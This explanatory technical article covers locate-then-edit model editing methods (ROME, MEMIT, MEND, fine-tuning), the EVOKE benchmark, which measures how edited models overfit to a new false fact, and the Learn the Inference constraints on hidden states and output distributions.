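# Constraining hidden representations and output distributions during model editing

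## How a fact is written into a language model

Model editing techniques change a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is far too expensive, so since around 2020 researchers have looked for ways to alter a small part of the network directly. An edit specifies a subject *s*, a relation *r*, the current object *o* and a new object *o\**, called the edit target. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately false example, in which the model should continue "Microsoft is founded by" with "Steve Jobs" instead of "Bill Gates". False facts make good tests because a model that gives the new answer almost certainly got it from the edit.

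Making the model complete that one sentence with "Steve Jobs" is easy, but the edited model then tends to produce "Steve Jobs" elsewhere, for instance as the answer to "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" Zhang and colleagues named this failure editing overfit. Several groups have since proposed penalties against it, some of which keep the model's internal states close to a reference, while others do the same for its output. These penalties all apply to an editing procedure from 2022, whose designers started from a theory of where a language model stores its facts.

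### Tokens, layers and the MLP

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two small open models that served for most of the early editing work. At every layer each token has a current vector, its hidden state, and the layer adds two things to it:

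$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *i* counts tokens and *l* counts layers. The term *a* comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. A token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

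The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them (γ is a normalisation step):

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\big)$$

Mor Geva and others proposed in 2021 that such a module works like a memory of keys and values. The first matrix turns the hidden state into a key, and the second turns the key into a value that the layer adds to the hidden state. If the key stands for Microsoft, the value holds things the model has learned about Microsoft. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole second matrix *W* as one such memory. It puts the keys in the columns of a matrix *K* and the values in the columns of *V*, and assumes that training has found the *W* that makes *WK* as close to *V* as possible. Writing a new fact then means adding one more key and value.

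### The two-step account of recall

To find which layer should take the new pair, and at which token, Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value. If this brings back the right answer, that state carried the information needed for the answer.

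Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, the noise cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state early in the prompt, at layer 15 of the last token of the subject's name, regained a surprising 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over a run of ten layers, gave a peak gain of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention.

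In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They also translated the hidden state at the last subject token into vocabulary words. By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject; for "Iron Man", these included *Marvel*, *Stark* and *armor*. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

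Later layers instead use attention to select the answer from the many candidate words in the subject's hidden state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update to the end of the prompt had the correct answer as its top word, even though that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state.

Put together, these results give a two-step account of recall. First, facts about the subject gather at the last token of its name, mostly through the MLPs of the early and middle layers. Then attention in later layers picks out the fact that the relation calls for and carries it to the end of the prompt. (Geva and colleagues count a further step in between, in which the relation itself reaches the end.)

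The subject representation is the hidden state at the last subject token, at a given layer. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, this state can't depend on the relation, which comes later in the sentence. The state at "Microsoft" is therefore the same in "Microsoft is founded by" and "Microsoft is based in", and an edit that changes it does so for every prompt that begins with the company's name.

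The account does not fit every model equally well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing and found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but severing them had little effect, and the results became consistent only when the researchers zeroed each module's output over five layers at a time. The four models they discuss in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

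Geva and colleagues also mention that one can change a stored fact by editing weights outside the places where tracing locates it. The two-step account is decent evidence about how GPT-style models recall facts, but weaker evidence about which weights an edit has to change.

### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues based their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this picture. ROME changes only the second MLP matrix, *W*, of a single layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). It uses a key that represents Microsoft, a value that makes the model answer "Steve Jobs", and a formula for writing the pair into *W*.

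**The key.** The text before a subject slightly changes its hidden state, so ROME averages over several contexts. The model itself generates short random texts *x<sub>j</sub>*, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 in the reported settings. ROME puts each in front of "Microsoft" and records the MLP's internal vector at the last subject token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Leaving out the prefixes lowered the method's overall score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

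**The target vector.** The value has no such direct recipe, and ROME searches for it. With all weights frozen, it replaces the MLP's output at "Microsoft" with a trial vector *z*, runs the rest of the network, and looks at how probable "Steve Jobs" has become after the prompt *p*. The measure is cross-entropy, which compares a predicted distribution with the desired one. With a single desired answer it reduces to the negative logarithm of that answer's probability, so it is zero at certainty and grows without limit as the probability falls:

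$$\mathcal{L}_{edit}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\,[\,o^* \mid x_j + p\,]$$

This is the edited-fact loss. Gradient descent computes which small change to *z* would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the total loss falls to 0.05. At that point "Steve Jobs" has a typical probability of at least 95% (e<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.951), compared with the 27% that GPT-2 XL gave on average to facts it already had. The resulting vector, *v\**, is the target vector.

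**The weight update.** What remains is algebra. ROME wants a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns *v\** exactly for the key *k\** and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The original *W* already minimises the first expression, so it satisfies *WKKᵀ = VKᵀ*. Adding the constraint through a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives *ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ*. Subtracting one equation from the other, and writing *C* for *KKᵀ*, leaves a closed-form solution:

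$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column vector times a row vector. Because the list of old keys is unavailable, ROME estimates *C* from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. An edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

It is worth working out what the update does to some other key *k*:

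$$(\hat W - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction equals 1 when *k* is the Microsoft key and should be small for keys that have little in common with it. The edit should therefore have little effect on a question about Amazon, but it applies in full to any question about Microsoft. Whether Microsoft's other properties stay intact depends entirely on the target vector, and the edited-fact loss contains no term for those properties.

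### MEMIT, fine-tuning and MEND

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT searches for a change δ to the subject representation at the last of these layers, *L*, so that *z = h<sup>L</sup> + δ* makes the model output *o\**. It then works upwards from the lowest layer. Each layer *l* takes on a share 1/(*L* − *l* + 1) of whatever gap remains between the current state and *z*: a sixth at layer 3, a fifth at layer 4, and all that is left at layer 8. After every layer MEMIT recomputes the hidden states, since a change low in the stack alters what the layers above receive. The weight change at each layer is

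$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

where *K*<sub>1</sub> holds the keys of the new facts, *R* the gap that each key's value has to close, and *C*<sub>0</sub> the Wikipedia statistic multiplied by a weight that protects old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference from ROME neatly: ROME demands that the new association hold exactly, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares fit, and that relaxation is what permits a closed-form update for a whole batch.

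Fine-tuning, the simplest alternative, runs gradient descent on the weights themselves until *o\** is probable enough. A variant called FT-L (or FT+L) also limits how much each weight can change. MEND trains a second network that converts the fine-tuning gradient for a new fact into a low-rank weight update.

The methods update the weights differently, but Zhang and colleagues observe that they share a primary objective, which is to make *o\** likely after the edit prompt. They suspect that overfitting starts with this objective. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe ROME and MEMIT as fine-tuning in two stages, gradient descent on a vector followed by least squares on a matrix. This description is useful because a penalty on the first stage can leave the second untouched. Such a penalty is a plug-in constraint,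 a loss term added to an existing method without changing the rest of it.

### How researchers score an edit

Efficacy measures whether the edited model gives the new answer, *o\**, to the edit prompt. Paraphrase measures the same for a reworded prompt, such as "Who established Microsoft?" Some tests require *o\** to be the model's top answer. Others, including CounterFact, the dataset of false facts released with ROME, only require *o\** to be more probable than the original answer.

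Locality is the degree to which unrelated answers stay as they were. *InstructEdit* (2024) measures it as the rate at which predictions on out-of-scope prompts match those from before the edit. CounterFact has a narrower version, the neighbourhood score. It takes other subjects for which the old answer *o* is true and checks that *o* is still more probable than *o\**. These are the results of Meng and colleagues for single edits to GPT-2 XL, in percent:

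| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The editing methods differ little in efficacy. Fine-tuning gets a perfect efficacy score but makes most answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. Limiting how much the weights can change prevents much of that damage but lowers the score on paraphrases. Of these methods, only ROME does well on efficacy, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its three scores fall to about 50 each, while MEMIT still scores 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7 respectively.

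ROME's neighbourhood score deserves some suspicion, though, because neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject, and the formula for other keys shows that ROME should do well on these by construction. Prompts that keep the subject and change the relation, such as "When was Microsoft founded?", are riskier, but the table doesn't report results for them.

Portability measures how well the model answers questions that require reasoning from the new fact. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the metric with three kinds of test: replacing the subject's name with another description of it, reversing the relation, and reasoning one step onward from the new fact. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the last kind with an edit that changes who the President of the United States is, after which the model should also name the new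 president's party. In the Microsoft case, the model's answer about the founder's college should change from Harvard to Reed.

In the 2023 tests, most editors did poorly on portability, which measures whether a change carries over to related facts, although ROME and MEMIT scored above 50%. Nearly all of them failed on reversed questions. The exception was IKE, which scored over 90% on two models. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, relying on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information or examples in its prompt. Several later constraints use an unedited model with the fact in its prompt as the reference for how an edited model should behave.

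### Two restraints from 2022

The loss that ROME minimises has a second term, which the description of the search left out. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping *P* and *Q* generally gives a different number. Meng and colleagues apply it to the prompt *p′* = "[subject] is a":

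$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{L}_{edit}(z) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_{m:=z}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[x \mid p']\big)$$

The penalty term is meant to prevent a problem called essence drift. A vector that makes "Steve Jobs" likely after "Microsoft is founded by" might do so by making Microsoft look less like a company to the model. The term therefore penalizes changes from the unedited model's next-word distribution after "Microsoft is a".

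The strength of the KL penalty depends on its weight, λ, and the published values differ widely. The ROME paper sets λ to 100, while the MEMIT paper gives the default in ROME's public code for GPT-J as 0.0625, which is 1,600 times smaller. The search stops at a total loss of 0.05, so a weight of 100 allows a divergence of at most 0.0005, which is practically no change. A weight of 0.0625 would allow a divergence of 0.8, enough for the probability of a continuation to rise from 45% to 100%. MEMIT's published objective has no KL term, but *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists the same 0.0625 among its settings for MEMIT, so the weak penalty evidently remained in use in practice.

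The other restraint limits the size of the vector change. For MEMIT on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues keep its length below three quarters of the length of the original hidden state:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \tfrac{3}{4}\,\|h^{L}\|_2$$

When a gradient step takes δ past the limit, the clamp scales it back without changing its direction. On the larger GPT-NeoX, the limit is three tenths. The ROME paper mentions only weight decay, a mild pull towards small values. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that both methods use the clamp and a high learning rate, and they test the side effects of that learning rate.

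Three quarters is a loose limit. It allows the new subject representation to point up to about 49 degrees away from the old one, in any direction, while a limit of three tenths allows about 17 degrees. The essence penalty applies to the model's output, but only after one short phrase. The model uses the same altered vector to process "When was Microsoft founded?" as it does for the edit prompt, and neither restraint checks the answer.

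## EVOKE: measuring how often an edited model gives the new answer to the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues found editing overfit by asking edited models questions that take two facts to answer. They posted the work in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In the first experiment, they edited GPT-J, a model from 2021, and used questions from CounterFactPlus, a dataset that pairs each edit with a follow-up question like the one about the college of Microsoft's founder. The edit target in that example, "Steve Jobs", isn't a college, so a model should almost never give it as the answer, whoever it identifies as the founder. The unedited GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 0.27%. The average rose to 41.03% after a ROME edit and 25.80% after a MEMIT edit.

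The edits partly carried over to these questions. With ROME, the average probability of the correct answer (Reed College, in the Microsoft case) rose from 5.20% to 17.96%, and the probability of the old answer (Harvard) fell from 12.61% to 3.65%. But after editing, the edit target was more than twice as probable as the correct answer.

One edit moved the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun to Portugal, and the question was what the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is. The fine-tuned GPT-J repeatedly answered "Portugal". The models edited with MEMIT and ROME also answered "Portugal", though the ROME-edited model mentioned a sentence later that Portugal's capital is Lisbon. This is only one case, but it fits the averages, since the ROME-edited model could produce both facts it needed and still gave the wrong answer first.

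Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues define overfitting as an edited model becoming more likely to answer *o\** to questions that mention or imply *s* or *r*, even though the correct answer has nothing to do with *o\**. The term comes from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on anything else. In model editing, the training set is a single sentence, sometimes with random text in front of it.

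### Five measures

For each question, Zhang and colleagues look at up to three possible answers: the edit target *o\**, the correct answer after the edit (*ans*), and the answer that was correct before it (*ori*). Three of their measures are average probabilities and two are counts:

- **Direct Probability (DP)** is the probability of *o\**.
- **Correct Answer Probability (CAP)** is the probability of *ans*.
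- **Original Answer Probability (OAP)** is the probability of *ori*.
- **Editing Overfit Score (EOS)** is the share of questions for which *ans* is more probable than *o\**.
- **Answer Modify Score (AMS)** is the share of questions for which *ans* is more probable than *ori*.

EOS needs a warning. The paper's prose describes it as the proportion of cases in which the model favours *o\**, but the formula counts the opposite cases:

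$$\text{EOS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[\,P(ans \mid prompt) > P(o^* \mid prompt)\,]\,\big]$$

The published numbers are consistent with the formula, so a high EOS is good, despite the name. On the two-step questions, GPT-J scores 94.16% before any edit has made *o\** more likely and 34.91% after editing with ROME.

The score also depends on only two answers. The unedited GPT-J scores 94.16% without having the new fact, because "Reed College" is an unlikely answer but "Steve Jobs" is even less likely. An edit that failed completely would score about the same. EOS is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the edit worked, such as the paraphrase score and, for two-step questions, AMS. ROME raised AMS from 30.66% to 80.92%, so in about four out of five cases the answer that follows from the new fact had become more likely than the old one.

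### The benchmark

EVOKE, short for "Evaluation of Editing Overfit in Knowledge Editing", contains 1,489 edits, all of them to false facts. One edit changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and the six tasks then look like this:

| Task | Prompt | Correct answer | Prompts in EVOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia | 1,489 |
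| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia | 2,062 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | (a question about the best-known food of Spike Hughes's home city) | Cheesesteaks | 822 |
| Prefix distraction | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |
| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is | Musician | 458 |
| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |

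Zhang and colleagues score the two recall tasks, efficacy and paraphrase, with AMS. The other four are overfit tasks, in which "Philadelphia" is always wrong. The edit should change the answer in only one of these, multi-hop reasoning. In the other three, the correct answer is the same before and after the edit, so CAP and OAP are equal.

EVOKE takes most of its material from older datasets. Relation specificity reuses the neighbourhood prompts of CounterFact, and prefix distraction puts the new fact in front of those prompts. Subject specificity draws on RippleEdits, a dataset about the side effects of edits. The researchers used GPT-4o to supply the missing original answers for the multi-hop questions, then checked these against what the unedited GPT-J could recall. They also had GPT-4o reword questions whose phrasing hinted at the new answer.

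The subject task is by far the smallest. It probably also has its own set of edits, because Ye and colleagues report that EVOKE's main split has 1,031 edits, which leaves exactly 458, one for each subject question. If so, comparing the subject and relation scores also means comparing different edits. With 458 questions, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, far smaller than the differences below. Researchers still use the benchmark. *FisherEdit* (2026), for example, applies the first 1,000 edits in EVOKE's main split to a model in batches of 100, without resetting it between batches.

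### Subject or relation

Zhang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-2 XL (2019), GPT-J and Llama-2-7B (2023). The table below gives the GPT-J results in percent. The first column is the paraphrase score and the others are EOS. Higher is better in every column.

| GPT-J | Paraphrase | Multi-hop | Prefix distraction | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
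| Unedited | 15.47 | 94.16 | 64.81 | 80.35 | 84.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.73 | 25.55 | 4.58 | (see below) | 9.74 |
| FT-L | 45.44 | 85.77 | 56.30 | 77.07 | 80.24 |
| MEND | 54.17 | 84.43 | 29.40 | 33.84 | 53.09 |
| ROME | 99.27 | 34.91 | 32.57 | 6.77 | 79.64 |
| MEMIT | 95.23 | 50.49 | 39.32 | 17.69 | 82.14 |

On other questions about the edited subject, ROME scores 6.77%, or 31 questions out of 458, against 368 for the unedited model. The average probability of the edit target on these questions rises from 0.63% to 54.15%, so a ROME-edited GPT-J will readily say that Spike Hughes's profession is Philadelphia. MEMIT's average is lower, at 33.45%. When the question keeps the relation and changes the subject, both methods score within five points of the unedited model, and the edit target's average probability is 2.51% for ROME and 0.95% for MEMIT. ROME's update formula predicts this difference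 between the two kinds of question, and the other two models show it too. On Llama-2-7B, for example, MEMIT's subject score falls from 97.38% to 23.36%, while its relation score falls only from 82.92% to 78.08%.

Fine-tuning and MEND tie the new answer to both the subject and the relation. For fine-tuning, the GPT-2 XL results are more reliable, because the GPT-J entry on subject questions looks like a misprint. It combines an average probability of 0.38% for the correct answer with an EOS of 61.5%. On GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning lowers the subject score from 85.59% to 51.31% and the relation score from 79.61% to 40.81%. MEND lowers them to 36.03% and 44.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods learn to map the whole prompt to *o\**, so either half of the prompt can trigger the new answer. Neither method has an equivalent of ROME's key to confine the change to one subject.

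FT-L seems to avoid overfitting, but its paraphrase score is only 45.44%, which means that the old answer is still more probable than the new one for more than half of the reworded questions. MEND has a similar problem. In this table, the methods whose edits work on reworded questions also overfit.

Prefix distraction lowers even the unedited model's score. Adding one sentence about Spike Hughes and Philadelphia before the Max Mosley prompt reduces GPT-J's score from 84.28% to 64.81%, presumably because language models tend to repeat words from their context. After a ROME edit, the same sentence reduces the score from 79.64% to 32.57%. The sentence contains the edited subject, so the model's attention can pick up the altered hidden state at "Hughes" while completing a sentence about someone else. This explanation is inferred from how ROME works, and EVOKE does not test it directly.

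Other researchers diagnose the subject problem similarly. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) describes a "subject-dominant shortcut" and traces it to the search for the target vector, not to the weight update that follows. The search accepts any vector that makes *o\** likely after the edit prompt. Ye and colleagues describe the difficulty as an ambiguity. Researchers intend a MEMIT edit to update one relation of a subject, but an edit that makes the model output *o\** whenever the subject appears satisfies the same objective.

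### The same test on newer models

GPT-J was already three years old when EVOKE came out, so it was fair to wonder whether better models would have the same problem. Ye and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, both from 2024, and on the more recent Qwen3.5-9B. They report an overfit rate, the share of questions for which *o\** is more probable than the correct answer. This is the complement of EOS (ties aside), so lower is better here:

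| Overfit rate, % | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject specificity** | | | |
| Unedited | 2.18 | 2.40 | 6.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.21 | 99.78 | 91.70 |
| MEND | 25.98 | 24.02 | 51.31 |
| ROME | 57.42 | 50.87 | 67.25 |
| MEMIT | 72.93 | 70.31 | 75.33 |
| **Relation specificity** | | | |
| Unedited | 10.44 | 16.16 | 13.79 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.22 | 98.40 | 93.11 |
| MEND | 60.12 | 50.03 | 84.36 |
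| ROME | 15.50 | 19.39 | 18.35 |
| MEMIT | 18.28 | 21.15 | 18.60 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model favours the edit target on 70% to 75% of the other questions about the subject. The relation scores worsen by five to eight points. On multi-hop questions, MEMIT's overfit rate is 43.43% for Llama, 45.26% for Mistral and 28.59% for Qwen, compared with 5% to 15% for the unedited models. All these figures come from plain text completion, and the same edited models often did much better when given the multi-hop questions in chat format.

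The Qwen result is worth noting because of the earlier finding by Choe and colleagues that attention does more of the work of recall in Qwen-based models. If the two-step account fits Qwen less well, that has not made MEMIT's edits any less attached to the subject. (Choe and colleagues looked at much smaller models, so the comparison is loose.)

Two details differ from the 2024 results. MEND now overfits much more to the relation than to the subject, instead of about equally to both. MEMIT, which had overfit less than ROME on GPT-J, overfits to the subject more than ROME on all three newer models, as it already did on Llama-2-7B. Different settings may explain part of this. Ye and colleagues report a clamp of four times the length of the original hidden state for MEMIT on Llama-3.1, compared with three quarters of that length in the original GPT-J setting.

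Xiaotian Ye was a joint first author of both papers, and both use the same benchmark, so this was not an outside replication. But the effect is too large to depend on small experimental choices, and others in the field say the weakness persists. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) lists it among the open problems: most methods still anchor an edit to its subject and struggle when the same subject appears with a different relation.

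### Four general remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods for reducing overfitting before proposing their own.

**Limits on the weight change.** FT-L caps the change in each weight at a fixed amount ε:

$$\|\theta_{edited} - \theta_{original}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The researchers varied ε from 0.000005 to 0.0005. A looser limit improved efficacy and paraphrase scores but increased overfitting, which was severe by the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory. (They write that EOS rises as overfitting gets worse, the same reversal as before.) The limit restricts how far the weights move but doesn't control which questions the movement affects. MEMIT showed a similar trade-off on GPT-2 XL, where many edits failed under the usual clamp on the hidden vector. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the clamp from 0.75 to 1.25 before the edits succeeded as often as on GPT-J.

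Editing more facts at once barely changed MEMIT's scores. The researchers tried batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, and scores on paraphrases and most overfit tasks fell slightly as the batches grew. Larger batches would not fix a problem caused by having a single training example, because each fact still comes with only one sentence. An edit about Microsoft gives the search no information about how to edit a fact about Spike Hughes.

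MEMIT had overfitted less than ROME on GPT-J, and an obvious difference between them is that MEMIT edits several layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the number of edited layers from two to six, always ending at layer 8. Editing more layers raised EOS scores and slightly lowered paraphrase scores, and they concluded that spreading the update over several layers is generally beneficial.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, though, because the researchers kept the product of the clamp and the number of layers constant. With six layers the clamp is 0.75, so with two it must have been 2.25, and the two-layer edit could move the subject representation three times as far. The improvement may come from the smaller movement and have little to do with the number of layers. The later results, in which MEMIT overfits to the subject more than ROME, also count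 against layers as the explanation. Even on GPT-J, the six-layer version leaves the subject score at 17.69%, far below the unedited model's 80.35%.

The last remedy, **data augmentation**, adds training sentences, and its effect depends on the kind of sentence. MEMIT's search normally uses the edit sentence together with five copies that have random text in front. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra sentences for each edit and tried two versions. One replaced the five copies with paraphrases, such as "Microsoft was established by". The other added five true facts about the same subject, such as that Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond.

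Paraphrases improved the paraphrase score and made every other score worse. The additional facts improved all four overfit tasks.

The loss function makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose the search has arrived at a bad vector *z* that makes "Steve Jobs" likely after any mention of Microsoft. The edited-fact loss for this vector is close to zero. It is also close to zero for every paraphrase, since each of them mentions Microsoft and ends in "Steve Jobs". Paraphrases therefore give the search no reason to leave the bad vector, and they strengthen the habit of answering *o\** however the sentence runs. With other facts included, the search minimises something like

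$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log P_z[\,o^* \mid p(s,r)\,] \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log P_z[\,o_i \mid p(s,r_i)\,]$$

where each *r<sub>i</sub>* is another relation of the same subject and *o<sub>i</sub>* its true object. The bad vector now does very poorly on the second term, because it makes "Steve Jobs" likely after "Microsoft is headquartered in" and leaves little probability for "Redmond". This is the only one of the four remedies that lets the search see a question to which *o\** is the wrong answer.

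The gain on subject specificity may be inflated, because the researchers had GPT-4o write the added facts in the same form as that task's test prompts. This similarity is less likely to explain the gains on multi-hop reasoning and prefix distraction. In practice, someone has to collect and check true facts about every subject before editing it, and the loss covers only the relations in those facts. Zhang and colleagues wanted a penalty that needed no extra facts, so they used the unedited model's behavior when the new fact is in its prompt.

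## Learn the Inference: three losses copied from a model that reads the new fact

Zhang and colleagues call their remedy for overfitting Learn the Inference (LTI). They put the sentence "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" before a query and record how the unedited model processes it. They then search for an edit that makes the model process the query the same way without the sentence. They want the model to recall the new fact much as it recalls its other facts, rather than repeat "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft is mentioned.

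LTI depends on the context-guided model, which is the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues kept this prompt as short as they could. They left out the worked examples that many prompt-based methods add, because examples push a model towards a particular format, which the edit would then also have to imitate. The prompt's opening words, "Imagine that", come from a simple baseline that Roi Cohen and others used in the RippleEdits paper.

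### One edit from start to finish

Write *G* for the unedited model, *p(s, r)* for the edit prompt, and ⊕ for joining two pieces of text. ROME-LTI, the version built on ROME, then works as follows:

1. Run *G* on "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs. Microsoft is founded by". Record the hidden state at "Microsoft" in some layer *m*, and the probabilities for the next token.
2. Run the same network on "Microsoft is founded by" alone, but add a vector *h* to the MLP's output at "Microsoft" in a lower layer *l*, the one that ROME will edit.
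3. Compare this run with the recorded one, compute which small change to *h* would lower the total loss fastest, make that change, and repeat.
4. Add the final *h* to the original MLP output. The sum is the target vector, which goes into ROME's formula for the new weights.

All weights stay frozen until step 4. The formulas below use *G′* for the edited model, but during the search *G′* is the original network with one vector added. The recorded run never changes, so LTI records it only once per edit. LTI therefore takes much less work to prepare than data augmentation with true facts about every subject.

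### The subject representation

The Subject Representation Constraint (SRC) compares the two runs at the last token of the subject's name:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SRC} = D_{KL}\Big(P_{G'(v_s^l \mathrel{+}= h)}\big[v_s^m \mid p(s,r)\big]\ \Big\|\ P_{G}\big[v_s^m \mid (s,r,o^*)\oplus p(s,r)\big]\Big)$$

The subscript *s* marks the last subject token and the superscripts give the layer, so *v<sub>s</sub><sup>m</sup>* is the vector at "Microsoft" in layer *m*. The expression *v<sub>s</sub><sup>l</sup>* += *h* means that *h* goes in at layer *l*. (Elsewhere in the paper *v* stands for the output of an MLP, but the text about SRC refers to hidden states, and the rest of this explanation does too.)

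The reference prompt contains "Microsoft" twice, and only the hidden state at the second occurrence makes sense as a target. "Steve Jobs" comes after the first "Microsoft", so the state there can't reflect the new answer. The state at the second can include both the relation and the new answer. The unmodified network produced it from ordinary text, so it should also retain the model's information about Redmond or Windows.

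SRC's anchor differs from MEMIT's. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) describes MEMIT's search as keeping the new vector close to the model's original representation of the subject. That representation reflects the old fact that Bill Gates founded Microsoft, so a successful edit has to move away from it, and a strong enough pull towards it would make the edit fail. SRC's anchor has already shifted in response to the new fact, so the search can, at least in principle, satisfy the constraint and make the edit at the same time.

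The anchor may still not have moved far enough. In the reference run, the last token of the prompt can attend directly to "Steve Jobs" in the preceding sentence. The query repeats that sentence's wording, so the model can copy what followed the same words without passing the new fact through the second "Microsoft". The edited model gets no such sentence, so its new answer has to come from the subject's altered state. If the context-guided model mostly copies, SRC pulls the hidden state towards a vector that contains little of the new fact, while the rest of the objective requires that state to contain it.

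Any text in front of a subject shifts its hidden state, so the reference state also differs from the original in ways unrelated to Steve Jobs. ROME allows for this by averaging its key over several contexts, but SRC, as published, uses only one. Some of what the search copies may therefore be just the effect of the preceding words "Imagine that".

### The next-token distribution

The Output Distribution Constraint (ODC) makes the same comparison at the end of the network:

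$$\mathcal{L}_{ODC} = D_{KL}\Big(P_{G'(v_s^l \mathrel{+}= h)}\big[y \mid p(s,r)\big]\ \Big\|\ P_{G}\big[y \mid (s,r,o^*)\oplus p(s,r)\big]\Big)$$

Here *y* is the next token after the prompt. Before LTI, editing methods had already trained towards the output of a model with the fact in context. LTI adds a target for the intermediate hidden state. The two comparisons follow the two-step account of recall. SRC applies to the subject's hidden state before attention uses it, and ODC applies to the resulting output distribution.

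ODC teaches part of the edit by itself. If the context-guided model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 50% and spreads the rest over other continuations, matching that distribution already makes "Steve Jobs" fairly likely. Unlike the ordinary edited-fact loss, ODC also specifies how likely the other continuations should be.

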